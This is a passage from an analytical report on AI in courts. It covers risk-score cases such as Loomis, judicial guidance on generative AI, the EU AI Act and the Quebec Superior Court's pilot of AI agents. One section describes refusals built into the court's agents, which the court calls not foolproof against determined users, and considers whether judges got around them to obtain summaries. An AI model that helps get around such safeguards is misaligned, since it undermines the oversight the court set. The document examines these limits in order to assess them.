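The court reasoned that a score contains someone else's judgments. The LSI-R asks a probation officer to rate, for example, how much an offender's attitudes need to improve, and a judge who has heard the evidence may disagree. The LSI-R manual also states that the tool was never designed to help establish the just penalty. Within those limits, the court said judges should consider the scores if possible, and it disapproved of a lower court's view that scoring models undercut individualized sentencing. It did not see double counting as a problem, since presentence reports often repeat other evidence.

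An appeal court can enforce Indiana's limit more easily than Wisconsin's, because a judge who lists a score as an aggravating circumstance does so openly. However, the line between the length of a sentence and the way an offender serves it is not always clear. Suspending four years of a six-year sentence changes only how the offender serves it, but can mean four years fewer in prison. Both approaches have since reappeared in guidance on generative AI, as task rules that list permitted and forbidden tasks, and effect rules that forbid any use that determines or shapes the outcome.

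The Supreme Court of Canada's *Ewert v. Canada* (2018) concerned the prison service, not a sentencing judge. Jeffrey Ewert, who is Métis (one of Canada's Indigenous peoples), had spent more than 30 years in custody. He challenged five tools the service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending, because their makers had developed and tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people. The scores were only one factor in decisions about his security level, temporary absences and parole, which would have counted strongly in the service's favor under *Loomis*.

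The Canadian court still ruled against the service, by seven votes to two. A statute required the service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about offenders was accurate. The service had known since 2000 that the tools might not work properly for Indigenous prisoners and had done no research to find out. Ewert did not have to prove that his scores were wrong. To keep using the tools, the service had to study whether they were valid for Indigenous prisoners. The two dissenters thought the statute required only accurate records of the scores.

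*Ewert* exposes a weakness in the inform-or-determine test, which limits the weight a judge may give a score but does not require the score to be valid. Wisconsin also lacked a validation study for its own population, but its court required only a warning. *Ewert* does not oblige judges to validate the tools they use, however, because the decision rested on a statute about prisons and Ewert's constitutional claims failed.

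Under EU law, producing a score can itself be a decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. A lender in Germany had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from the credit agency SCHUFA. The agency disclosed her score and broadly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions about contracts.

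The EU's data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The court held that SCHUFA's scoring was itself such a decision where the lender "draws strongly" on the score. A German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the law would be easy to circumvent. The applicant would also struggle to get an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Such automated scoring is unlawful unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a national law with suitable safeguards.

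The case was about lending, and the court did not discuss judges or define "strongly". But it relied on evidence of what usually happens after a low score, which the court in *Loomis* did not have. If researchers compared scores with sentences across hundreds of cases, they might find judges who start from the score, which no single transcript can reveal. They would have to interpret any agreement carefully, because a judge and a tool that use the same criminal record will often agree even if the judge never sees the score. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its own staff to disagree with tools like COMPAS in only about 10 percent of cases.

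### Criticisms of Loomis, and replies

Much of the criticism concerns the written warnings. A comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, *State v. Loomis* (2017), argues that they call for skepticism without specifying how much. For example, the warning about minority offenders mentions "questions" but not how serious they are. In Florida data that Larson and colleagues analyzed for the news organization ProPublica in 2016, COMPAS wrongly labeled Black defendants as future offenders at nearly twice the rate of white defendants, a finding that Northpointe disputes. Judges cannot work out for themselves how much to discount the scores, because the method is secret and most judges lack the training. The comment adds that official enthusiasm for these tools encourages judges to trust them, and that anchoring, the tendency of the first figure seen to influence later judgments, may raise a sentence without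 the judge noticing. It favors excluding tools with secret methods or limiting their use until more studies exist.

When the ruling came out, the law professor Danielle Citron similarly warned that people tend to rely on automated decisions even when they suspect a malfunction, according to EPIC's *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks* (2016). If that is right, judges may be influenced by a score even when a warning has made them suspicious of it.

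Defenders of the ruling can reply that judges have always predicted reoffending, usually by intuition, and that scores add information. The Indiana court cited research in which such instruments predicted risk better than officers' clinical judgment. But the tools are far from precise. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews studies that rate their predictions on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In studies with more than 500 people, sentencing tools scored between 0.57 and 0.75. Studies comparing algorithmic and human predictions had mixed results.

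According to the same review, risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and judges often override them. These findings are a better answer to the fear that judges will simply follow the tools. They are less reassuring about close cases, because a small average effect could come from large changes to a few sentences.

The critics have the stronger case on secrecy. Loomis could correct a wrong answer about his arrests, but he could not argue that COMPAS gave arrests too much weight. The secrecy also seems technically unnecessary. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that, according to attempts to reconstruct it, COMPAS works much like a simple weighted sum. Northpointe could presumably explain that in a page or two.

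The federal government told the US Supreme Court that risk scores raised "novel constitutional questions" but that *Loomis* was a poor case for settling them. Its reasons included the narrow uses the Wisconsin court had approved and the finding that the sentence would have been the same without the score, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Solicitor General files amicus brief regarding COMPAS in Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2017). The Supreme Court declined to hear the appeal in June 2017.

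### From a number to generated text

A risk score is easy to separate from the rest of a decision. A reader of the *Loomis* transcript can ignore the bar chart and ask whether the criminal record and the offense still justify six years in prison. That check does not work when a chatbot has drafted the reasons, because the draft will also cite the record and the seriousness of the offense. The main safeguard in *Loomis* depends on the reasons coming from the judge, but a judge who adopts the draft only appears to have given independent reasons, since the software supplied all of them.

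COMPAS also has a narrow purpose, which helped the Wisconsin court limit its use. A chatbot will answer almost any question a judge asks, including what the sentence should be. It can also influence the sentence without recommending one, for example by leaving a mitigating fact out of a summary. It is then very hard to tell whether the tool "determined" the sentence, because the judge never saw the fact that might have changed it.

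A chatbot's answer can be easier for a judge to check than a risk score because it can cite supporting testimony or statutes. COMPAS gave Judge Horne three risk scores without reasons. The chatbot's explanation may not describe how the model produced the answer, but the judge can still look up the testimony and statutes. The parties usually can't check the answer because they don't see it, whereas Loomis had the same COMPAS report as the judge.

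The duty in *Ewert* to find out whether a tool works is harder to apply to a tool that generates text than to a risk score, which researchers can test by counting who reoffends. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that the legal correctness of an opinion is intrinsically difficult to measure. A court could easily test whether a chatbot invents cases, but testing whether it weighs mitigating evidence sensibly would be much harder.

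The reasoning in the SCHUFA judgment is the most applicable to software that drafts judgments. A court that kept the drafts could compare them with the final judgments and count how often judges changed the outcome. If they almost never did, it would be hard to describe the drafts as merely preparatory. But as with scores, the judges might have agreed with the drafts because they were good. A judge could help to settle which explanation is right by writing down a provisional outcome before opening the draft. This would not prove that the final decision was independent, but it would be better evidence than an assurance given after someone has appealed.

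## What the guidance documents permit and forbid

Courts and judicial councils agree that AI may not decide a case, but they disagree about much of the work that comes before the decision. A chatbot can translate a contract, summarize a witness statement or propose a criminal sentence, so anyone writing guidance on generative AI has to decide which of these tasks a judge may give it.

### Five sets of guidance compared by task

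The table's English column combines the judiciary's guidance of October 2025 with its position statement of October 2026. The Quebec column covers the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, common guidelines that the heads of the province's courts signed on 31 August 2026. The Canadian Judicial Council's guidelines date from 2024. For Australia, the table covers the Supreme Court of Victoria's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence by Judicial Officers* (2026) and the Supreme Court of New South Wales' *Guidelines for New South Wales Judges*, which Chief Justice Andrew Bell issued in November 2024 for every court in the state.

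"Permitted" includes tasks that a judge may give to AI only with checks. "Cautioned" means that the guidance discourages the task or allows a narrow version of it. "Forbidden" covers "should not" as well as "must not." Quebec's guidelines are formally only recommendations, but they use both phrases.

| Task | England and Wales | Quebec | Canadian Judicial Council | Victoria | New South Wales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
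| Translation | Silent | Permitted, except for draft judgments | Permitted, with a privacy warning | Silent | Silent, except for a ban on submitting draft judgments |
| Correction and rewording | Silent | Permitted, except for draft judgments | Permitted, with a privacy warning | Permitted (proofreading) | Forbidden for draft judgments |
| Summaries of case material | Permitted | Permitted if strictly descriptive | Silent | Permitted | Silent |
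| Legal research | Cautioned | Cautioned | Permitted | Permitted as an aid | Cautioned |
| Routine drafting: emails and memos | Permitted | Permitted for some administrative tasks | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Routine drafting: descriptive parts of a judgment | Silent | Permitted if the judge checks and adopts the text | Silent | Silent | Forbidden |
| Drafting reasons | Cautioned | Forbidden | Silent | Forbidden | Forbidden |
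| Assessing evidence and credibility | Cautioned | Forbidden | Silent | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Deciding the outcome | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden by implication |

Some of these entries are interpretations. The Victorian guidelines forbid generative AI for "judicial decision-making" without mentioning drafting. The ban probably covers the reasons too, because the guidelines describe the judge's work as reaching a decision and, where appropriate, giving reasons for it. The New South Wales guidelines forbid using AI to formulate "reasons for judgment," which in Australian usage normally means the whole written judgment, including its descriptive paragraphs. They do not expressly forbid asking a chatbot who should win. Bell presumably saw no need, since judges may not use AI for the reasons or for analyzing the evidence.

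Guidance may forbid a task without mentioning it. The Canadian Judicial Council's guidelines omit several tasks because they rely on the broad principle that no judge may delegate the decision. A judge who asks a chatbot for draft reasons and then revises them heavily could argue that this is not delegation. Superior court judges in Quebec can't make that argument under their own guidelines, which rule out using AI to draft the analytical parts of a judgment "in whole or in part."

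Among everyday tasks, the guidance documents disagree most sharply on whether a judge may use AI to correct a judgment the judge has already written. In Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says*, Sir Colin Birss, the English judiciary's lead judge for AI, describes uploading his finished judgments to the judiciary's secure chatbot, which looks for inconsistencies. He calls this an extremely helpful use of AI and says it is "not judging the case." A judge in New South Wales or Quebec who did the same would breach the local guidelines. A judge in Victoria could probably do it with an approved tool, if a search for inconsistencies counts as proofreading.

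Quebec's confidentiality rules make its permissions narrower than the table suggests. Judges should not enter draft judgments, notes on a pending case, or anything protected by law or court order into a chatbot. They may not enter confidential data or data that identifies people. They should also avoid using generative AI on recordings of hearings until the courts have evaluated tools for handling them. According to an optional checklist attached to the guidelines, very little material connected with a judge's deliberations falls outside these categories.

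A Quebec judge who wants a summary of testimony would therefore usually have to remove the identifying details first, then check the summary against the notes, recording or transcript. The guidelines acknowledge that this checking can cancel out the time saved. A judge who is in doubt should not use AI.

The courts had reasons for being strict. The newspaper La Presse reported in March 2026 that a Quebec decision cited cases that did not exist, which raised the possibility that a judge had used generative AI. The report created a sense of urgency among the judges working on the rules, according to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026). The courts also had no approved and secure AI tool to offer, and the guidelines list the arrival of secure court systems as a reason for revision.

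English judges have the opposite problem. They have a secure tool, but much of their detailed guidance is about other products. The 2025 guidance tells judges to turn off the chat history in public chatbots and to treat anything they type there as published to the world. But in November 2025 a justice minister, Sackman, told Parliament that judges had secure versions of Microsoft Copilot (*Courts*, 2025). The 2026 position statement allows judges to use only approved tools, according to Rose (2026) in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*. These tools must keep data in the UK, protect it to the standard businesses expect, and have no access to the web.

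The 2025 guidance warns against using current public chatbots for legal analysis. Read literally, this warning doesn't cover a secure version of Copilot. The position statement partly fills this gap. According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, it prohibits AI from determining the outcome of a case or displacing the judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or exercise of discretion. A ban on "displacing" these still allows AI to assist with them. The 2025 guidance similarly allows AI to assist with the evidence but not to replace the judge's own reading of it. This is why the table has "cautioned" for England rather than "forbidden", as it has for Quebec.

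### How early a general limit applies

Guidance for judges usually sets a general limit on AI's role in deciding cases, and the wording affects how early in the judge's work that limit applies. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI* collects many examples. In Brazil, the National Council of Justice's Resolution 615 of 2025 allows judges to use AI as support under human supervision, provided they remain responsible for the final decision. A 2025 policy in the Indian state of Kerala forbids using AI to arrive at "any findings, reliefs, order or judgement."

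Suppose the judge in the leaking roof case asks a chatbot whether the builder left out the waterproof layer. The judge thinks about the answer, accepts it, works out the damages and signs the order. Under the Brazilian clause, the judge can fairly claim to have made the final decision. In Kerala, the judge would have broken the rule before signing the order, by using AI to arrive at a finding.

Hong Kong's clause is broad in another way, because it requires judges to ensure that AI does not "usurp or encroach upon" their judicial functions. Encroaching presumably takes less than usurping, so a judge could break this rule while still making every decision personally. It is unclear, though, how much influence on the judge would count as encroaching.

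In the United States, the rules differ by state. Delaware's judges may not delegate their decision-making even to AI the courts have approved. In South Carolina, judges and staff may not use generative AI to draft orders or opinions "without direct human oversight and approval." This implies that they may do so with oversight and approval, which Quebec and New South Wales would forbid if the draft contained the reasons for the decision.

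The federal courts' interim guidance warns against delegating core judicial functions such as deciding cases. The Administrative Office of the United States Courts also told Senator Grassley that it recommends extreme caution, "especially if using AI to aid in addressing novel legal questions." This advice distinguishes requests by how unsettled the law is, whereas a list that permits legal research treats looking up the usual limitation period the same as researching a question no court has answered. The distinction makes sense because, when a question is new, a model has few earlier decisions to draw on and the judge has few to check the answer against.

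The New York State Unified Court System's *Interim Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets binding rules for judges and other staff. They may use only approved generative AI products and must take AI training, according to The Law Reporters' *New York State Courts Issue AI Use Policy for Judges and Staff* (2025). The policy treats generative AI as useful for drafting documents and summarizing long ones, as Bloomberg Government's *NY Court System Issues Rules for AI Use by Judges, Staff* (2025) notes, but warns that its output may be wrong, fabricated or biased.

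International bodies have also proposed limits. Draft guidelines from the Council of Europe, the organization behind the European Convention on Human Rights, would guarantee access to a human judge and provide that AI output is never binding. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, recommends in a draft revised in May 2025 that judges disclose when they use generative AI to draft rulings and put the chatbot's text in quotation marks with a citation. The draft also recommends that the parties have a chance to challenge decisions that AI has supported.

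UNESCO assumes that some AI-written text will appear in rulings and tries to make it visible by having judges put it in quotation marks. A New South Wales judge who did this would be documenting a breach of the state's guidelines. Judges in England generally do not have to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment. New Zealand's judges need not disclose that they used a chatbot, whereas Colombia and the Vatican require disclosure. Where disclosure isn't required, the parties will seldom know enough to complain that AI played too large a part in the decision.

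Canada's Federal Court has promised not to use AI, and in particular automated decision-making tools, to make its judgments and orders without first holding a public consultation. Read strictly, this commits the court only to a procedure and leaves open what it might do after consulting. That is hard to reconcile with the Canadian Judicial Council's unqualified statement that no judge may delegate the decision.

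### Courts in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI tools and classifies as high-risk those that help a judge research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a particular set of facts. The Act's preamble excludes tools for "purely ancillary administrative activities" that do not affect the administration of justice in individual cases, such as removing names from judgments or handling communication between staff.

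The EU AI Act allows courts to use high-risk AI systems under certain conditions. The supplier must manage the system's risks, document how it works, make it suitably accurate and design it so that people can oversee it. A court that uses the system has lighter duties, including assigning competent people to oversee it. The Act's preamble says that AI may support a judge's decision-making but should not replace it.

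The Act therefore mainly separates casework from office work. It puts legal research, which Victoria permits, in the same category as applying the law to the facts, which Victoria forbids. This classification doesn't show European judges where assistance ends and deciding begins.

An exception covers systems that pose no significant risk and do not materially influence the outcome of decisions. It can apply to a tool that performs a narrow procedural task, does preparatory work, or improves something a person has already finished. A program that proofreads a completed judgment seems likely to qualify. A program that summarizes the evidence is harder to classify. Summarizing is preparatory work, but a summary that leaves out one important fact could change the result.

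Suppliers were due to comply with the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force a few days before that and postponed the rules, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The rules will now apply to listed uses, such as those in courts, from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. Until December 2027, European judges will have to rely on their own courts' rules and the supplier's assurances.

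### Four kinds of rule

The limits in all these documents are task rules, effect rules, capability rules, or tool rules. Task rules and effect rules both appeared in the cases on risk scores. Capability rules are based on what current AI does badly, so they could change as AI improves. Tool rules depend on which product the judge uses.

| Kind of rule | Example | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Task rule | "Gen AI should not be used for editing or proofing draft judgments" | New South Wales |
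| Effect rule | No use that "has the effect or purpose of determining the legal outcome" | Quebec |
| Capability rule | "the current public AI chatbots do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning" | England and Wales |
| Tool rule | Judges and staff "must only use AI tools approved by the Court" | Victoria |

Task rules are the easiest to follow, because the judge can apply them before opening the software, and the easiest to explain to a new law clerk. But they are only as precise as their task names. "Summaries," for example, covers both a list of filing dates and a two-page account of a disputed conversation. The lists of tasks are also incomplete. Victoria's guidelines say that supportive uses "include" organizing case materials, producing summaries and chronologies, helping with legal research and proofreading, so the judge must decide whether any other use is similar enough.

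An effect rule forbids a harmful use whatever the judge calls it, but to follow the rule the judge has to know the effect. In *Loomis*, nobody could tell from the transcript whether the score had changed the sentence, and a judge may be no better at predicting how a chatbot's answer will affect their thinking. The Quebec clause eases this problem by covering purpose as well as effect, because judges at least know why they are asking.

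Quebec's guidelines also try to make the effect rule workable by distinguishing two kinds of selection. AI may help report what someone said or wrote, and in what order, as long as the judge can check it at the source. Only the judge may decide which of those statements are relevant, decisive or credible. In the roof case, a chatbot could report that a neighbor saw tiles come off during the storm, but it could not add that this supports the builder. The distinction is clear for single sentences like these but less clear for a summary, which has to leave things out, usually because they don't seem to matter.

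The advantage of capability rules is that a judge can test the reason behind them. The English guidance's claim that AI analysis is unconvincing was about the public chatbots of October 2025. If a judge finds a newer model's analysis convincing, that claim is no longer a reason not to use it. The judge may still not be allowed to use the analysis, but for a different reason, such as the position statement's rule against displacing judicial reasoning.

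The Supreme Court of Victoria no longer bases its rule against AI decision-making on AI's capabilities. Its earlier guidelines for litigants explained that AI was not used for decisions "because it does not engage in a reasoning process," or in one specific to the case. During the Victorian Law Reform Commission's inquiry, the court said it had no plans to issue guidelines for judges. In October 2025, the Commission recommended that Victoria adopt such guidelines and that they ban AI decision-making but not supportive uses. The court's guidelines of May 2026 follow that recommendation and give no reason for the ban. The ban is more durable without a stated reason, because nobody can reopen it by showing that a new model reasons, but judges have less help in unclear cases.

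The strict rules in New South Wales may partly reflect the limits of current technology. Bell called himself "unapologetic" about his court's equally cautious practice note for lawyers, but accepted that better technology might address some of his concerns, according to Lawyers Weekly's *Chief justice not ready to scrap restrictive gen AI rule*. UNSW's *GenAI use in litigation* (2026), a list of Australian court guidance, marks the practice note as under review and still includes the judges' guidelines.

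Quebec's guidelines combine both approaches. They assert that generative AI does not understand the law, which is a claim about capability, and that judging is an exclusively human act, which does not depend on capability. The ban on delegation applies however sophisticated a system becomes, so it would still hold if the claim about understanding were wrong.

Rules about which AI tools judges may use mainly protect information. Victoria's court considers confidentiality and other risks when it approves tools, and England has requirements about where data is stored. These rules are important for privacy but do little to separate assisting from deciding, because a judge can ask an approved tool for a verdict as easily as an unapproved one. Delaware addresses this problem by banning delegation to approved AI. England addresses it partly through a steering group, chaired by the lead AI judge,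 that must assess new uses of AI as well as new products before they go ahead.

A rule about a tool can also affect which tasks make sense for it. With web access disabled, a chatbot has to answer from its training and whatever documents or databases the court has connected to it, so it is much better suited to summarizing a case file than to finding recent judgments.

### One request under the four rules

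Suppose the judge in the roof case uploads the pleadings and witness statements and types, "List the weaknesses in the claimant's case." The chatbot replies that the homeowner's expert inspected the roof more than a year after the storm, that there are no photographs from before the storm, and that the neighbor saw tiles come off in the wind.

To apply a rule based on tasks, the judge must first identify the task. In New South Wales, the request looks like the "assessment or analysis of evidence" that judges may not give to AI, so it is not allowed. In Victoria, it is unclear whether the request is allowed, because it goes beyond a summary, but the list of supportive uses is open-ended and the judge has not asked the AI for a decision.

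The judge could easily relabel the request as one for a summary. The builder's lawyers have probably made the same three points in their written submissions. If the judge asks for a summary of those submissions, which Victoria's guidance clearly permits, the reply may be almost identical. But the points in the submissions come from a party, and the homeowner has had a chance to answer them. A chatbot that has read the whole file may find a fourth weakness that neither side has mentioned.

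Quebec's effect rule forbids the request even if the judge later rejects the whole list, because calling something a weakness means interpreting the facts and their relevance. The English position statement is also an effect rule, but it probably permits the request. A judge who tests each point against the evidence has not let AI determine the outcome or displace the judge's own assessment. The answer is less clear if the judge reads the list first and then looks through the statements for confirmation, although the request and the reply are the same. Quebec's optional checklist includes a question about whether judges formed their own analysis before consulting the tool, but the question applies only to uses that Quebec's ban on interpretation doesn't cover.

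Under the English capability rule, the judge should not put the request to a public chatbot of the kind available in October 2025, because its analysis would not be convincing. The rule offers little guidance on a secure tool or a much better model. It is also meant to prevent bad analysis, whereas Quebec's judges would have to refuse even a perfect list. An excellent list might influence the judge more than a poor one, so an effect rule can become harder to satisfy as models improve and the reason for a capability rule disappears.

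Under a tool rule, only the product matters. The rule lets the judge go ahead with a court-approved tool but forbids using ChatGPT on a personal phone, even for a harmless chronology of the same case.

| Rule applied | May the judge make the request? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| New South Wales task rule on analyzing evidence | No | Presenting the request as a summary of submissions, though even that is doubtful |
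| Quebec effect rule | No | Asking only what each witness said |
| English effect rule | Probably | Letting the list replace the judge's own assessment |
| English capability rule | Not recommended with a public chatbot | A better model |
| Victorian tool rule | Yes, with an approved tool | Using a different product |

None of these rules deals directly with one-sided requests. The judge has asked only about weaknesses in the homeowner's case, and will get a list that makes that case look worse. Judges have a general duty to be impartial, which should lead them to ask about both sides. But that fairer request involves twice as much evaluation, so the rules in Quebec and New South Wales forbid it just as clearly.

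## Translation, correction and rewording

When a judge asks a chatbot to correct the grammar of a memo, the judge has already decided what the memo should say. The software needn't supply any facts or law, and the judge can check its work by comparing the two versions. Checking an answer to a legal question is harder, because the judge has to find and read the authorities. This is why courts that otherwise restrict AI severely often allow it for translation, correction and rewording.

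The argument holds only if the judge wrote the original or can read it. A judge who cannot read Polish and asks a chatbot to translate a Polish contract must rely on the software for the contract's contents, and therefore for evidence, even if the judge calls the task translation.

Few courts rule out AI for language work altogether. One exception is the Newfoundland and Labrador Court of Appeal, which does not approve any use of generative AI by judges or law clerks, according to Canadian Lawyer's *How Canada’s courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI*.

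The Canadian Judicial Council now treats rewording and translation differently. On 20 October 2026 it replaced its 2024 guidelines with a second edition that sorts judges' uses of AI into permitted, high-risk and forbidden, as Vernier (2026) reports in *IA : le Conseil canadien de la magistrature trace la ligne rouge*. Judges may use AI to improve the form of a text they have written. Translating preliminary reasons is high-risk, and the judge must have the result independently checked. A plausible reason is that judges can check a rewording of their own text but may not know the other language well enough to spot a wrong legal term in a translation.

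The second edition applies to federally appointed judges, including those of Quebec's Superior Court and Court of Appeal. Quebec's own guidelines also cover those judges, and advise against giving AI a draft judgment even for translation. A judge can comply with both by following Quebec's stricter advice. The difference may not matter much yet, because the Council forbids putting court documents into tools outside the court's control, and Quebec's courts had no approved tool of their own when they signed their guidelines in August.

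Canadian law requires the federal courts to publish precedent-setting final decisions in English and French at the same time. The Comité d'action's *Répertoire d’initiatives liées à l’intelligence artificielle (l’IA) dans les tribunaux judiciaires*, a directory of AI projects in Canadian courts, describes how the service that supports the federal courts chose a machine translation tool. From March to August 2024, its legal linguists graded three commercial products on 62 decisions from 13 areas of law. A legal linguist carefully revises every translation the chosen tool produces. The judge has already decided the case, so a bad translation can't change the outcome, but it can mislead people about what the court decided.

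### The Superior Court of Québec's pilot

Most judges do not have a legal linguist to revise their texts. The Superior Court of Québec's *Evaluation Report Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how such judges use AI for language work. It describes the 14-week trial of Microsoft tools mentioned earlier. Several of the court's judges were already using ChatGPT and similar products on their own, and the court wanted to offer them a safer alternative.

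Forty-two judges volunteered. The court sorted them by area of law, region and comfort with technology, then chose 22 at random from within those categories. Some had access to the tools throughout, some lost it before the end, and some received it late. The court had planned a control group of judges without the tools but dropped it because weekly meetings and individual support for participants left too little time to run one.

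The judges in this pilot used nine agents, chatbots that the court had set up for one kind of task each. Six of them searched a fixed set of documents, such as the Criminal Code or the Blue Book (the court's internal manual on family law). The court's staff wrote ten test questions or texts for each agent and scored the answers.

| Agent | Sessions | Average test score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing Assistant | 479 | 9.3 |
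| Translator | 154 | 9.8 |
| Code of Civil Procedure | 67 | 8.9 |
| Civil Code of Québec | 54 | 9.0 |
| IT Technician | 40 | 8.6 |
| Blue Book 2.0 | 38 | 7.0 |
| Citation Agent | 33 | 8.8 |
| Criminal Code | 17 | 7.8 |
| Bankruptcy Act | 11 | 9.0 |
| All agents | 893 | |

The Writing Assistant and the Translator accounted for 71 percent of the sessions. Use of most agents grew during the pilot, but use of the Criminal Code agent fell by 15 percent and use of the Bankruptcy Act agent fell by 45 percent.

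The Translator received full marks for fidelity to meaning on all ten texts. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a tool that distorted the meaning of one text in four would still have about a 6 percent chance of translating all ten correctly. The Writing Assistant averaged 9.8 for fidelity, so the scorers must have found a change of meaning in at least one text, and its lowest mark for legal vocabulary was 7. The court acknowledges that its staff scored the answers against their own expectations, and that judges' real questions are more complex than the test questions.

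The Citation Agent, which corrected the format of references, scored ten on nine questions and zero on the tenth, where it invented the first name of a journal article's author. (The court reports an average of 8.8, but these scores average 9.0.) A judge would have had little reason to doubt the name, since the task was only to correct the reference's format. Users gave this agent a 90.9 percent approval rating, and the court suggests they may not notice such rare errors.

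### Built-in refusals

Before the pilot, the Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial intelligence governance framework* (2025) set limits on the agents. The court configured them to decline requests to help with a judge's decision-making, draft any part of a judgment, interpret texts, summarize long documents or give legal opinions. It also limited how much text they could handle at once. Each session began with a reminder to verify the output.

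The court warns that such instructions are "not foolproof against determined users" and says it also relies on training and on judges' professional obligations. The refusals were probably hardest to enforce in the two most popular agents, the Writing Assistant and the Translator. The agents for statutes could only reproduce passages from their documents, but these two had broader instructions because the court could not confine writing and translation to a single format. Software that rewrites any paragraph a judge pastes in may not detect that the paragraph comes from a judgment.

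The court's scoring criteria covered the quality of answers but not whether an agent refused when it should. Six judges said they had used the agents to summarize texts or documents. This does not prove that anyone got around the restrictions, because the judges may have summarized only short ones, which the settings did not rule out.

A setting that works with one model may also fail with the next. When Microsoft updated the model to GPT-4.1, the agents' behavior changed enough that the team delayed the launch by several weeks to retest them all. GPT-4.1 is now old, so the pilot's scores probably understate what current software can do.

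### What the judges reported

Nineteen of the 22 judges answered the final survey, and 15 of them used the agents at least several times a week. Revising text was the most common use, followed by translation and help with writing (12 judges each) and legal research (10). Sixteen said the agents made some tasks more efficient, and 14 found the answers reliable enough for preparatory work.

Four judges said the agents had sometimes pointed them in a wrong or misleading direction. Only nine agreed that the answers needed significant verification, although the court required judges to verify everything. The other ten may have found language work quick to check, or may not have checked it very carefully. Some participants worried that they would come to rely on the tools too much.

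Sixteen judges said the agents had been useful without undermining their autonomy or judgment, and no respondent reported that AI had influenced a decision. But judges may be unaware of this influence, as the discussion of risk scores in *Loomis* showed. In the pilot, the court measured satisfaction and the quality of answers to its own test questions. It did not compare decisions or drafts that judges wrote with and without the agents, so the pilot cannot show whether language help affects outcomes.

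The staggered access is a reason to be careful with the survey answers. All 13 judges who still had access at the end thought AI was compatible with the judicial function under a clear framework, but only three of the six who had lost access agreed. Losing access shouldn't change a judge's view of what judging requires. The difference may be chance, since the groups were so small, but the judges may also have been partly rating their experience of the project.

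Confidentiality limited what the pilot could test. Under the governance framework, data was supposed to stay on servers in Canada, but the court could not guarantee that all processing would happen there. It therefore told judges not to enter personal information or confidential information about ongoing cases, so the results provide little evidence about using AI to polish a pending judgment, where a change of meaning would do the most harm.

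In April 2026 the court recommended offering the agents to any of its judges who wanted them. It also proposed letting the writing agents handle more complex exchanges while keeping the main restrictions, including the refusal to give legal opinions. Some participants had complained that the settings were too restrictive. Looser settings would make the writing agents more useful, but judges would have to do more themselves to separate language from substance.

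### When a change of wording changes the case

Suppose an accused in an arson trial told the police, in Quebec French, "J'ai échappé la bougie." In Quebec, *échapper* used this way means to drop something by accident. A chatbot might translate the sentence as "I dropped the candle," which is natural English but leaves open whether the accused did it on purpose. If intent is the only issue in the trial, the translation has removed important evidence for the defense.

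A judge who reads French can catch this, but the English sentence is so ordinary that other judges have no reason to question it. Asking the chatbot to translate the English back into French may not help, because it could produce "J'ai laissé tomber la bougie," which looks like a faithful match and is just as vague about intent.

A court interpreter could make the same mistake, but the parties' lawyers would be there to object, which they can't do when the judge obtains a translation privately. The guidelines of the Cour supérieure du Québec and the province's other courts avoid the problem by allowing AI translation only for texts the judge has written. Where guidance permits translation without this limit, judges have to notice for themselves that the usual reason for permitting it does not apply to testimony they cannot read.

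Asking a chatbot to make a paragraph more persuasive can change the judge's assessment of the evidence. In the leaking roof case, the judge might write, "I prefer the evidence of the homeowner's expert, although he did not inspect the roof until more than a year after the storm." The chatbot might return, "The homeowner's expert gave compelling evidence, and the delay before his inspection does not weaken it."

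The judge wrote the original and can easily compare the two versions, so the rewording meets the condition for safe language work. But the new sentence adds a finding the judge never made, that the delay does not matter. The judge had treated the delay as a point in the builder's favor that was outweighed by other things. The rewording removes that concession, which the builder's lawyers could have used on appeal.

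The request to make the paragraph more persuasive is partly at fault, because the software has to strengthen the support for the judgment's conclusion, which is a matter of substance. Quebec's guidelines permit only "purely linguistic" changes, which would exclude this request even if the paragraph were not part of a draft judgment. The request should also fall outside the Canadian Judicial Council's permission to improve the "form" of a text, although a judge could easily think of persuasiveness as a matter of style. It would be safer for the judge to ask the software which sentences are hard to follow and then rewrite them personally.

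Even a chatbot asked only to correct a judge's draft can change its legal meaning. Suppose the judge writes that the court "may" order the losing side to pay the winner's legal costs, and the chatbot makes the prose firmer by changing "may" to "must." The sentence now describes a duty instead of a discretion. If the judge overlooks the change and orders costs on that basis, the order rests on a mistake of law. The same change in the order itself could turn the builder's option to repair the roof into an obligation.

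Ordinary document comparison software marks every altered word, so a judge can easily find this error in a lightly corrected page, where "must" would stand out. If the chatbot has reworded every sentence, the software marks the whole page and the judge has to compare the meaning line by line. Light correction is therefore much safer than wholesale rewording, although guidance documents often put the two in the same category. A judge can also ask the chatbot to list its changes, but the list may leave out an important one.

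## Summaries of submissions and evidence

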